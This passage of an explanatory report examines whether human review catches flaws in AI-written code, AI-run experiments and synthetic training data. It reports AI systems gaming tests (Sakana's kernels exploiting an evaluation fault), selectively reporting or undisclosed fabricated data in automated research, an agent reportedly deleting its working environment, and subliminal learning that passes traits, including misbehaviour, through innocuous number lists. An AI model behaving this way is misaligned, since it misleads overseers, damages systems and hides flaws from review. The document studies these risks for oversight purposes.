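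The agents' share also fell over time, mainly between the second and third quarters of each project's own history with agents. For a project that had used agents for eight months, each quarter lasts two months. The researchers suggest that reviewers learned the agents' weaknesses or that the agents improved. Part of the fall may simply be because later changes had had less time to cause a bug that somebody noticed.

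The tracing method is also unreliable. In an earlier evaluation that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite, only 39% of the changes it identified as the cause of a bug had caused it, and it missed a third of the changes that had. These errors probably affect both groups, but they tend to hide any real difference between them.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed about 649,000 lines of code after merging and found that developers did not change agents' lines sooner than human-written lines in the same projects. Agents' lines lasted longer when each pull request had equal weight, but the difference was no longer significant when each line had equal weight, which let a few huge pull requests dominate. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the later changes to agents' code and 32.5% of those to human-written code.

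A line that nobody changes may still be wrong. The Hindi filter would have counted as stable code for the ten weeks before anyone noticed the problem. Rahman and colleagues also checked 325 merged pull requests attributed to agents by hand and found that people had made all the substantial changes in 6% of them and some of the changes in another 22%. This would tend to make agents and people look more alike in the comparison than they are.

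The other study, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), is far larger, covering over 60 million bug fixes. When a person fixed a bug in a file, an AI had made the previous change to that file less often than chance would predict. But this measure counts only fixes made by people, so it leaves out any cases where developers ask an agent to repair its own mistakes.

Older laboratory results look worse for AI than results from real projects. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, analysed more than 500,000 samples and found more high-risk security weaknesses in the AI-written ones. The AI samples were isolated functions written by models that are now old, and nobody had corrected them. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, compared AI-written code in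 real projects with older human code from the same projects. They found only small differences on more than 50 measures, although the security results varied by programming language. They think developers' careful use of AI may explain why the gap is smaller than in the laboratory. This is plausible, but their method relied on comments in which developers admitted to using AI, and those developers may be more careful than most.

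The field evidence so far therefore gives little reason to think that an accepted change is more likely to contain a bug if an agent wrote it than if a person did. But all of this evidence comes from public projects, so an AI developer would have to measure how many bugs get past review in its own internal code to know whether the same is true there.

### How long human-written flaws stay hidden

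People also write flaws that survive review, some of them for years. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) estimated that a security vulnerability typically goes undetected for 218 weeks, just over four years. By the report's own account, this figure is probably too high, because it counts from the oldest version that might be affected. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) traced 549 vulnerabilities in Android and generally put their minimum lifetimes at 300 to 800 days.

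*What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) cites a lower estimate from a 2017 study by Li and Paxson. They calculated the median lifetime of security bugs in each project, and the median of those figures was 438 days. Other bugs lasted longer.

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who use AI to write code. Respondents found most bugs in that code easy to identify. The hard ones came from misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases, which resemble the mistakes developers make themselves.

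If review fits AI-written code poorly, it fitted human-written code poorly too. Developers coped because they also tested their code, watched how it behaved in use and fixed it when users complained. Most software flaws are easy to repair once someone finds them, as the missing constant in librealsense was, but a repair doesn't undo what happened in the meantime.

But these long lifetimes also weaken the reassuring comparisons between agents and people. The earliest agent in Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data appeared in November 2024, and they finished collecting data a year later. Rahman and colleagues typically followed unchanged lines for about seven months. If the typical security bug takes 438 days to find, neither team could have seen most of the ones agents introduced. The human changes in both studies were equally recent, so the comparisons were fair, but they mainly covered flaws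 that people find quickly.

### What changes when an AI writes the code

The clearest difference with AI agents is volume. Suppose a team merges 100 changes a month and 4% contain a hidden flaw, so it adds four flaws a month. With agents, it merges 300 changes a month and only 3% are flawed, so it adds nine flaws a month even though each change is less likely to have one.

If flaws stay hidden for 14 months on average, a team that adds 4 a month before adopting agents has about 4 × 14 = 56 undiscovered flaws in its code. After the team adopts agents and adds 9 a month, the total eventually reaches 9 × 14 = 126. To get back to 56, the team would have to cut the flaw rate to 1.3% or find each flaw in about six months. Finding flaws sooner may be more realistic, especially if AI tools get better at finding old bugs. More changes also leave reviewers less time for each one, which could raise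 the flaw rate.

AI authorship also affects who can explain the code. When an engineer writes a strange line, a colleague can ask why, though the engineer may not remember. When an agent writes one, the reviewer may be the first person to think about it. However, a company can keep the agent's instructions and a full record of its work, and few engineers leave a comparable record.

A third difference is that thousands of teams use the same few models. An engineer who doesn't know the rule about external causes will get it wrong in one hospital's software, but a model may repeat the mistake wherever anyone asks for such a function. Having the same model review the code may not help, because the gap that caused the mistake is likely to affect the review too. Zietsman cites software-testing research in which AI models' errors were tightly clustered while people's were widely spread. A model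 from another company is somewhat more independent, as Gemini's success with the fuel rule suggests, but all four models missed the diagnosis error.

One advantage of repeated errors is that finding one shows a team what to look for elsewhere. If the team's commits record which assistant wrote them, as those in Liu and colleagues' collection did, the team can search all of that assistant's changes for the same mistake. It can't do this for code that a developer copied from a chatbot without noting the source.

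## Sign-off rules for AI-assisted code at Amazon and LLVM

The EU and Colorado laws do not require a person to approve every change to a company's code, but many software projects have adopted such a rule themselves. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, which found that 118 had a policy on AI contributions and that 74% of those policies required human involvement. How well such a rule works depends on what the approver can see and how many changes they must approve.

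### The disputed rule at Amazon

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app were down for nearly six hours, and customers could not check out or see prices. This was one of four serious incidents on the site in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible for the technology behind the site, made the outages the subject of a staff meeting on 10 March. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a briefing note seen by the Financial Times listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among several factors behind a series of incidents. The Financial Times report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, adds that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Roytburg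 writes that, according to the Financial Times, the reference to generative AI disappeared from the note before the meeting.

Amazon replied in a public statement that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior colleague's sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

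Amazon has denied the rule, and there is no good evidence that it is in force now. The note may have described a plan that Amazon dropped or a practice in one part of the company, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the note. Early reports, such as The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, presented the rule as settled.

There is better evidence for a different measure. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems*, citing Business Insider, quotes Treadwell as announcing "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 systems that directly affect customers. The 90-day measure would have ended around June unless Amazon extended it. It applied to those systems whether or not an AI had helped make the change. Selecting changes by system seems more practical than selecting them by AI use, because an engineer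 may not think to mention a chatbot's advice, but a company can tell automatically which system a change affects.

A senior engineer's approval might not have prevented the one incident that Amazon connects with AI tools. A reviewer who knew the wiki page was out of date could have stopped the mistake, but one who relied on the same page would probably have approved it.

Prior approval works better when an agent is about to do something obviously destructive. GeekWire relays a Financial Times report about a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon Web Services system in December 2025. Reportedly, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. But a reviewer asked to let an agent delete a working system could see the danger without knowing anything about the later effects.

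### What LLVM expects of contributors

LLVM is an open-source collection of tools for building compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a computer can run. In mid-January, Kleckner (2026) was still discussing the wording of LLVM's AI policy with other developers in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*. The policy LLVM has since published lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and review all AI-generated code before asking anyone else to review it. The contributor counts as the author and "should be able to answer questions about their work during review".

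Contributors must also label changes that contain a lot of AI-generated material. They may not use AI to fix the simple problems that LLVM sets aside for beginners, or let agents act in the project's online spaces without human approval. If a pull request seems to break the policy, a maintainer can ask the contributor to justify it. Maintainers can also label it "extractive", which means that reviewing it takes more effort than the change is worth, and moderators can eventually lock the discussion.

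Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, argue that LLVM's policy is stricter than Article 14 of the EU AI Act because the article requires that people be able to oversee a system, while LLVM requires contributors to demonstrate that they understand what they submit. They add that contributors must answer without referring back to the AI, but LLVM's policy has no such condition. The closest passage only discourages people from passing reviewers' feedback to a language model.

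Even without that condition, the argument is sound for a single code change. An overseer could have all the training and authority that the AI Act requires and never have to explain a particular output to anyone. But Article 14 is broader in other ways, since it also covers monitoring a system in use and stopping it, while LLVM's policy mainly concerns what happens before a change is merged. LLVM can do little more than refuse contributions from people who ignore its policy.

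Questions can help reviewers find latent flaws because they aren't limited to the lines under review. If the reviewer of the data filter had asked which languages the tests covered, the answer "only English" might have led somebody to add a Hindi page. But the engineer could have explained every line of the filter correctly, so the rule would have helped only if the reviewer had thought to ask about languages.

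LLVM's rule also saves reviewers some work, because the contributor has to read the code first. In a survey of 239 practitioners, Rahman, Alam and colleagues found that reviewers did not reject pull requests just because AI wrote them. They wanted a limited change, an explanation, evidence of testing and someone who would remain responsible for the code after the merge.

These sign-off rules do not limit how much work reviewers receive. Manita and Amari compared the policies of six open-source organisations and found no caps on submissions or similar protection for reviewers, either in those policies or in the AI Act. They mention curl, a widely used data-transfer tool whose maintainer stopped offering rewards for security reports in February 2026. Submissions had reached about eight times the normal rate, and none of the AI-generated reports were valid, compared with more than 15% of all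 reports in the past.

### When the number of changes doubles

Suppose ten reviewers together handle 200 pull requests a week and spend 30 minutes on each, so each reviewer works 10 hours. If AI tools then multiply the volume by 2.09, the reviewers receive 418 pull requests a week. Each reviewer then needs 20.9 hours to keep spending 30 minutes per review, or can stay at 10 hours by cutting each review to about 14 minutes.

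The figure of 2.09 comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm. The firm's technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the firm also had 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled, as in the example.

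The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. If reading time grows in proportion, a 30-minute review becomes a 52-minute one. The ten reviewers would then each spend more than 36 hours a week on reviews, which leaves almost no time for their other work.

The firm coped mainly by having people review less:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
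| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

At these rates, the reviewers in the example would have commented on 78 of 200 pull requests a week before the increase and 88 of 418 afterwards, so the number without a written comment would have risen from 122 to 330. These figures do not measure attention directly, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

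By the end of the study, about 90% of the firm's pull requests were labeled as created by AI, so a rule like the one reported at Amazon would have covered nearly all of them. If three of the ten reviewers in the example were senior, and only they could approve AI-assisted changes, each would need about 63 hours a week to review them at 30 minutes per change.

Review is also thin in some AI research projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories for AI research and development. A person other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, although the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among the heaviest users of agents, the rate fell below 30%, or to about 40%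 when counting only repositories that were active throughout. Before agents were in use, people had reviewed only about half of these contributors' pull requests, so AI does not explain the whole difference.

### Whether less review let more errors through

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that the firm merged slipped from 91% to 85%, which they consider essentially flat. The share that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. In the week after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. This suggests that the developer was busier rather than that the change was faulty.

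These results count against the idea that code quickly deteriorates when people review less of it. Perhaps many of the reviews that people stopped doing would have caught little, or the AI reviewers found the same errors. People still engaged with much of the AI-written code. AI-labelled changes received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. In open-source projects, by contrast, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, although those from most agents also drew more comments.

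The measures are less informative about latent flaws. A stable merge rate is not reassuring if approval has become easier, and people reverse a change only after they notice a problem and trace it to that change. He and his colleagues looked for follow-up fixes within one or two weeks, too soon to catch a flaw like the Hindi error. The firm's output also grew fastest near the end of the study, so the changes made under the heaviest workload had the least time to cause problems.

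### Reserving close reading for high-stakes changes

Teams that cannot read all their code closely can concentrate on the changes that matter most. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes three levels of review for regulated businesses such as banks. If an agent will change how a bank approves credit, a person must approve the plan before the agent writes any code and approve the result before release. For most other code that affects customers, a person approves only the release. Internal tools, which Kang expects to make up 60–80% of the work, need only automatic tests and monitoring, with no human approval.

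This would solve the workload problem in the example. Under Kang's middle estimate, 10% of changes (42) are in the strictest level and 20% (84) are in the next. If the ten reviewers spent an hour on each change in the strictest level and 30 minutes on each in the next, they would finish in about 8.4 hours each. *Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026) similarly recommends senior review for AI-written code that affects a system's architecture or security. Neither proposal has much evidence. Kang's claim that graduated review preserves about 91% of the speed of unsupervised agents is an estimate without data from any company, and Gəruslu relies on eight sources, mostly blog posts and similar accounts by practitioners.

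The main difficulty is deciding which changes are important before anyone has examined them. Kang classifies a change by whether it affects a function that regulators care about, how close it is to customers, whether the company can reverse it and how sensitive the data are. The data filter would probably have looked harmless by all four criteria. Only engineers used the script, the web pages were public, and anyone could restore the old version in minutes. Whoever classified the change would have had to consider that a trained model is much harder to repair than a script.

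Kang's system moves a change to a stricter level if its classification is uncertain or the code feeds into a sensitive function. But Kang acknowledges that a confident wrong classification can still get through, and nobody doubted the filter.

A developer could avoid this particular mistake by putting all code that selects training data on a high-stakes list, much as Amazon did with its 335 retail systems. The filter would then have gone to a person for review. But a person had already approved it, and a closer reading alone would probably not have changed that decision.

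Relaxing review because nothing has gone wrong so far is also risky. Kang would allow a type of task to move to a lighter level of review after at least 20 clean releases in a row, if rejections were also few and the compliance team agreed. Suppose one change in 50 contains a serious flaw. Even if every flaw showed immediately, there would be a 67% chance of 20 clean releases. If flaws take ten weeks to appear and an agent makes 20 changes in two weeks, the record will look clean almost regardless of the quality of the code.

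Random checks would help a team find mistakes in its classification. In the example, reviewers could closely examine 5% of the 293 changes that would otherwise receive no human review. Checking these 15 or so changes a week would take each reviewer 45 minutes, which still fits within the original 10 hours. If several of them affected customers or a training run, the team could move that kind of work to a stricter level. But the other 95% would remain unread, and the checks would reveal only problems that a careful reviewer could recognise at the time.

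## AI-run experiments whose errors do not show in the write-up

The reviewer of a code change at least sees the changed lines. When an AI system runs an experiment, the person who approves the result may see only a report with a description of the method, a table of scores and a conclusion. Even if everything in the report is true and clearly written, the result can be wrong because of something the report leaves out.

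### How a good report can describe a bad experiment

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train a model on the training data, use the validation data to choose between versions, and save the test data for a final measurement. The test score is a fair guide to how the model will perform on new data only if the test data did not influence the earlier steps.

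Test data sometimes leaks into training data. Suppose a model can answer 70% of new questions, and 100 of the 1,000 test questions also appear in its training data. If it has memorised those 100 answers, it gets all of them right, plus 630 of the other 900, and scores 73%. The researchers don't know about the overlap, so they write in their report that they trained on one collection and tested on another.

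A metric can also reward the wrong thing. If a team wants short, accurate summaries but scores each one by how many facts it includes from the original, the method that writes the longest summaries will probably score highest.

Bugs in the evaluation script can also go unseen in the write-up. Suppose a script checks whether a new program gives the same answer as an old one. It runs the old program, leaves the answer in memory, and then gives the new program the same memory for its answer. A new program that does nothing will pass, because the old answer is still there, and it will be extremely fast. The report will show every answer as a match.

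If the report defines the summary metric, a careful reader could question it from the report alone. But they would need the data to find the leak and the script to find the bug.

### The best of 20 runs

An experiment can mislead even if the code and data are fine. Training a model involves chance, such as in the order of the training data, so the same method scores slightly differently each time. Suppose the existing method scores 70% on average and an agent tries a new method that makes no difference. Its scores also average 70%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so about two thirds of runs land between 68.5% and 71.5%. The agent runs the new method 20 times and reports only the best run.

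If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that is about 2.8 points, so the report will typically show 72.8% for the new method against 70% for the old one.

An ineffective method would score that high in only about 3% of runs, so a reader who assumes there was one run would reasonably be impressed. But the chance that at least one of 20 runs would score that high is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

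The agent could have exposed the error by running the winning version five more times and averaging the scores, which would probably have come within about a point of 70%. It could also have reported the best of 20 runs of the old method, so that both figures were inflated by about the same amount. A reviewer who doesn't know about the other 19 runs has no particular reason to ask for either.

### How two automated research systems chose their results

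People reported only their best results long before AI agents existed, but an agent can try many more versions of an experiment in a day. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can turn a research question into a finished paper without human help. They asked each system to work out the hidden rule that sorts sequences of coloured shapes into "accept" and "reject", a task they invented so that neither system could have seen it online. They looked for four kinds of failure.

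In a test for selective reporting, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory were each given sets of five finished experiments and chose the most promising one from each set. They should have ignored the test scores when choosing. In half of the trials, the test scores were reversed, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores when the test scores were unaltered, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials when they were reversed. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems therefore used test scores to decide what to report, which can inflate a result just as reporting the best of 20 runs can.

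To test for leaks, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data. Even a system that had found the true rule could then score only about 80% or 70%, so a higher score would be suspicious. They found no sign that either The AI Scientist v2 or Agent Laboratory had looked at the test data during training. But The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. In these runs, it had used a smaller sample of the data or made up a dataset, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and didn't disclose it in either paper. A reader who didn't know about the flipped answers would have seen only a very good score.

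The researchers found no evidence that the systems chose metrics to flatter their results, but some choices were arbitrary. When the instructions listed a particular metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs. When asked to choose four of 20 datasets, it took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets when it could see the best previous scores, making 47% of its choices from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't see them. Readers can't tell how a system chose its four datasets if the paper only names them.

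Both systems used older models, so these rates may not apply to current agents. But the reporting problem doesn't depend on the model, because any system that tries many versions has to leave most of them out of a short paper.

### What logs and code add

Luo and colleagues then tested how well an AI auditor could detect the four failures. They used one of Google's Gemini models and told it which failure to look for in each project. For each failure they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the problem. The auditor saw either the paper alone or the paper with the code and the logs, which record each step of the work:

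| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct verdicts | 51% | 74% |
| Flawed projects that the auditor flagged | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects that it wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as chance. Adding logs and code helped most with data leaks, where correct verdicts rose from 46% to 80%. The auditor also caught 67% of selective reporting cases, up from 32%. These gains make sense because a log can list all 20 runs and the code shows which files the training step loads. In the earlier formula *v* × *d*, logs and code increase *v*, the share of errors that a reviewer could see.

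These figures come from an AI auditor, so people might do better or worse. The researchers also created some of the flaws by hand, including the data leaks, and those may be easier to spot than flaws that arise naturally.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice, where flawed projects are probably less common than in the test. If 10 of 100 projects were flawed, an auditor with logs and code would flag about 8 of them and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so a person would have to examine 35 projects to find the 8 flawed ones. An auditor with only the papers would flag about 45 projects, of which 5 would be flawed, about the same proportion as if the person picked projects at random.

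Human reviewers may not use the code even if they have it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. About three quarters of the papers came with code. The AI reviewers, which used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could open all the files. In 28 comments, the scientists praised them for reading the code. In several cases, the AI reviewers had found bugs, data leaks or differences between the method in the paper and the one in the code.

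One AI reviewer compared the text of a paper that used neural networks in quantum physics with its code, and found that the paper described its central formula inconsistently. The scientist who assessed this criticism was impressed, and said they didn't regularly check code because it would take too much time.

Kim and colleagues did not count how often the human reviewers opened the code, so this comment is only weak evidence that people seldom do. But that is easy to believe, because the median paper had 18 code files, the average was almost 300, and journals typically ask scientists to review in their spare time.

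The scientists judged 82–86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms to be correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper. They often complained that the AI reviewers lacked knowledge of a field's norms. One AI reviewer faulted a particle physics paper for omitting details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis, although CERN, the physicists' laboratory, normally keeps such details internal. The AI reviewers sometimes reported information as missing when it was in the paper. An AI that reads the code therefore seems most useful if a specialist then decides which of its findings matter.

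### Two AI-written papers that experts rejected

Specialists can also find serious problems without reading any code. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the papers' authors to review the results. The papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

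One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to design an alarm that goes off when a model for analysing tables becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for use of the model and a separate computing budget.

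The agents did all the engineering, including fixing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments. The researchers intervened only to repair a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But they rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6.

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the personality paper. The agent had measured traits such as cheerfulness mainly by counting words typical of each trait in the model's answers. But it had also trained the model on text typical of the trait, so a high count might mean only that the model had learned the vocabulary. Africa called the measure "potentially circular". He also noted that the agent appeared to have chosen its five main traits by hand, and that the results did not hold up when it tested ten.

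Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the other paper. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked as an alarm, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen compared this to "proof by example". The agent had also proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions, which Nguyen recognised as a method other researchers had already published. This alarm did much worse on real changes in data than on artificial ones.

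Nguyen also noticed that the main text and an appendix described two different tests. He couldn't tell which one had produced the results, so he listed this as a question for the authors, though the code would probably have shown which test was used.

Finding these problems required the reviewers to know the subject well, read closely and ask what else could explain the results. The weak points were in the papers themselves, so the reviewers didn't need logs. Nguyen praised the agent's honesty about its limitations. Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better. In five cases, a subordinate agent had made up or misreported a result, but the main agent noticed each time and kept it out of the final paper.

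This is good evidence that expert review can stop bad research. It doesn't show that these experts would have noticed a data leak or 19 unreported runs, since the researchers found no such deception in these papers. The sample is also very small. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures.

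The agents could have learned about many of the problems before any person read the papers. Each had a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance. It questioned whether counting words could measure a trait. But it mixed serious objections with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how well the AI reviewer could tell good papers from bad, because it never saw a good one.

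Reviews like those by Africa and Nguyen are hard to get in large numbers. Their teams had worked on the same questions for months, and Kirgis and colleagues write that such a review takes days. If a company's agents finished 50 experiments a week and each review took two days, the company would need 20 specialists reviewing full time.

Ordinary conference reviewers have less time and often know less about the question. NeurIPS asks them to examine a paper's main arguments but doesn't ask them to check every line. When the conference had two committees review the same papers, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

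### Sakana's fast programs

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. Faster kernels make it cheaper to train and run AI models. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports the company's claim that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the equivalent operations in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

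Within days, an outside reader, @main_horse, tested some of the kernels and found that the system had managed to "cheat", which the newsletter Import AI (2025) compared to marking its own homework. A memory fault in the evaluation code had let kernels avoid the check for correct answers in some cases.

Sakana admitted the problem, thanked the reader and apologised in a statement reproduced on Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, relaying a Nikkei Asia report, quotes Ha as expecting the real gain to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level". At that level, the kernels would be at most twice as fast as the originals.

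The search method made this error more likely. The system generated many kernels and looked for the fastest ones that passed the test, so a kernel that skipped the real work had an advantage over one that did it. If only one kernel in 1,000 exploited the fault, a collection of 30,000 would contain about 30 of them, and they would tend to rank as the fastest, where the company would look for its best results.

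A reviewer who had only Sakana's report might have found the huge speed-ups suspicious, but the reader confirmed the fault by running the kernels. Publishing them was therefore a good safeguard. A company that keeps its experiments internal can't rely on outsiders to check them, so it would have to ask another employee to run the code.

The kernels came from a model that is now old, and Sakana has since improved its tests. In September 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented a revised system and a stricter benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), the revised paper also documents the earlier problem, showing kernels that passed a standard verification process with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Some did so by storing the right outputs for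 particular inputs, so they would have failed on others.

### Overriding a result that others have used

Sakana corrected its claim quickly, but other researchers still have to deal with the flawed kernels. More than a year after the apology, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its own kernels with Sakana's because no other large public collection had suitable results. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took Sakana's fastest kernel marked as correct and checked whether it gamed the test. If it did, they rejected it and checked the next fastest. They did not run the kernels themselves, so they relied on Sakana's reported speed-ups for those that passed.

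If nobody has used a result yet, a reviewer can override it by rejecting the report. This becomes harder once people have made decisions based on it. Suppose a team believes the best-of-20 report and adopts the new method, which it thinks scores 72.8%. From then on, the team drops any idea that scores less, including one that averages 72%. Two months later, somebody repeats the original experiment and finds that the new method really scores 70%, which is lower than the dropped idea's average.

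The team can withdraw the report in a minute. But the idea the team dropped was two points better than the method it kept, and that idea will stay dropped unless somebody remembers it. If the team also rejected four other ideas because they scored below the false 72.8%, it has to reconsider those too.

To override the result properly, the team therefore has to find and remake every decision that relied on it. This is manageable if each experiment's log records which earlier results it used. If repeating a comparison takes a day, retesting the five dropped ideas would take a working week. Without such records, somebody would have to go through two months of experiments to find the ones that used the false score. The team wouldn't have to repeat comparisons that ran both methods afresh, because those didn't depend on the 72.8%.

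## AI-made training data and model designs

A reviewer with the script, the logs and enough time could have found the errors in those experiments. With AI-made training data, even a reviewer who has everything can miss a problem, because thousands of harmless-looking examples can together produce a flaw that none of them contains. Developers already use such data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a few partners in April, lists synthetic data from other models among the model's training material.

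### How a preference passes through lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait produces data unrelated to that trait, and a "student" model acquires the trait by training on the data. In their experiments, the trait was a favourite animal or a tendency to misbehave, and the data were number sequences, computer code or written reasoning.

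The animal experiment is the simplest. It was repeated with openly available models by van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They proceeded as follows:

1. They instructed a copy of a model to love, say, pandas and think about them all the time. This copy was the teacher.
2. They gave the teacher the start of a number sequence and asked for up to ten more numbers. They collected 30,000 answers.
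3. They removed every answer that was not a correctly formatted list of numbers, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They trained the student on these lists. The student started as the same model as the teacher, but never received the instruction about pandas.
5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

The control was another student trained on lists that the same model generated without the instruction. If training on number sequences were enough to make a model prefer pandas, the control student would have changed too.

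The researchers also ran the experiment with politicians. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored Donald Trump, a student model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student.

A reviewer could have spent almost 28 hours reading all 10,000 lists, at ten seconds each, without finding anything to object to. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the lists of a teacher model that prefers pandas from control lists. Given one of each, it would pick the right one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues had also asked AI judges to find the trait in the data, without success. The share of visible errors, *v* in the earlier formula *v* × *d*,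 is therefore close to zero, so a more attentive reviewer would do no better.

A signal can be invisible in each list but strong in the whole collection. As a simplified example, suppose a teacher's trait makes it write the digit 7 in 10.5% of places instead of 10%. A list of ten digits then contains 1.05 sevens on average instead of 1, which nobody would notice. But 10,000 lists contain about 10,500 sevens instead of 10,000, and chance alone would typically shift the total by only about 95. Someone who counted sevens would see the difference, but they would need a reason to count them and a control collection. The real signal is harder to find, because van der Weijden and colleagues found no particular number that carried the preference.

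### Why the models need the same starting point

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. It concerns a teacher that acquired its trait through training, which changed its weights, and a student that starts from the weights the teacher had before. The theorem covers one step of gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce a model's error. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write the student's first step as

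δθ_S ∝ Jᵀ J Δθ_T

Here Δθ_T is the change in the teacher's weights, δθ_S is the first change in the student's weights, and ∝ means "is proportional to". J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output that the student imitates. J Δθ_T is the change in the teacher's outputs, which is all the student can learn from. Jᵀ, the same table with rows and columns swapped, converts that change into changes to the student's weights.

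Suppose a model has two weights and one output, and J is (2, 1). If the teacher's training changed its weights by (3, −1), its output changed by 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. The student's step is then proportional to (2 × 5, 1 × 5), or (10, 5). This step moves the first weight in the teacher's direction and the second in the opposite direction. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding them gives 3 × 10 + (−1) × 5 = 25, which is positive, so the student moves towards the teacher overall.

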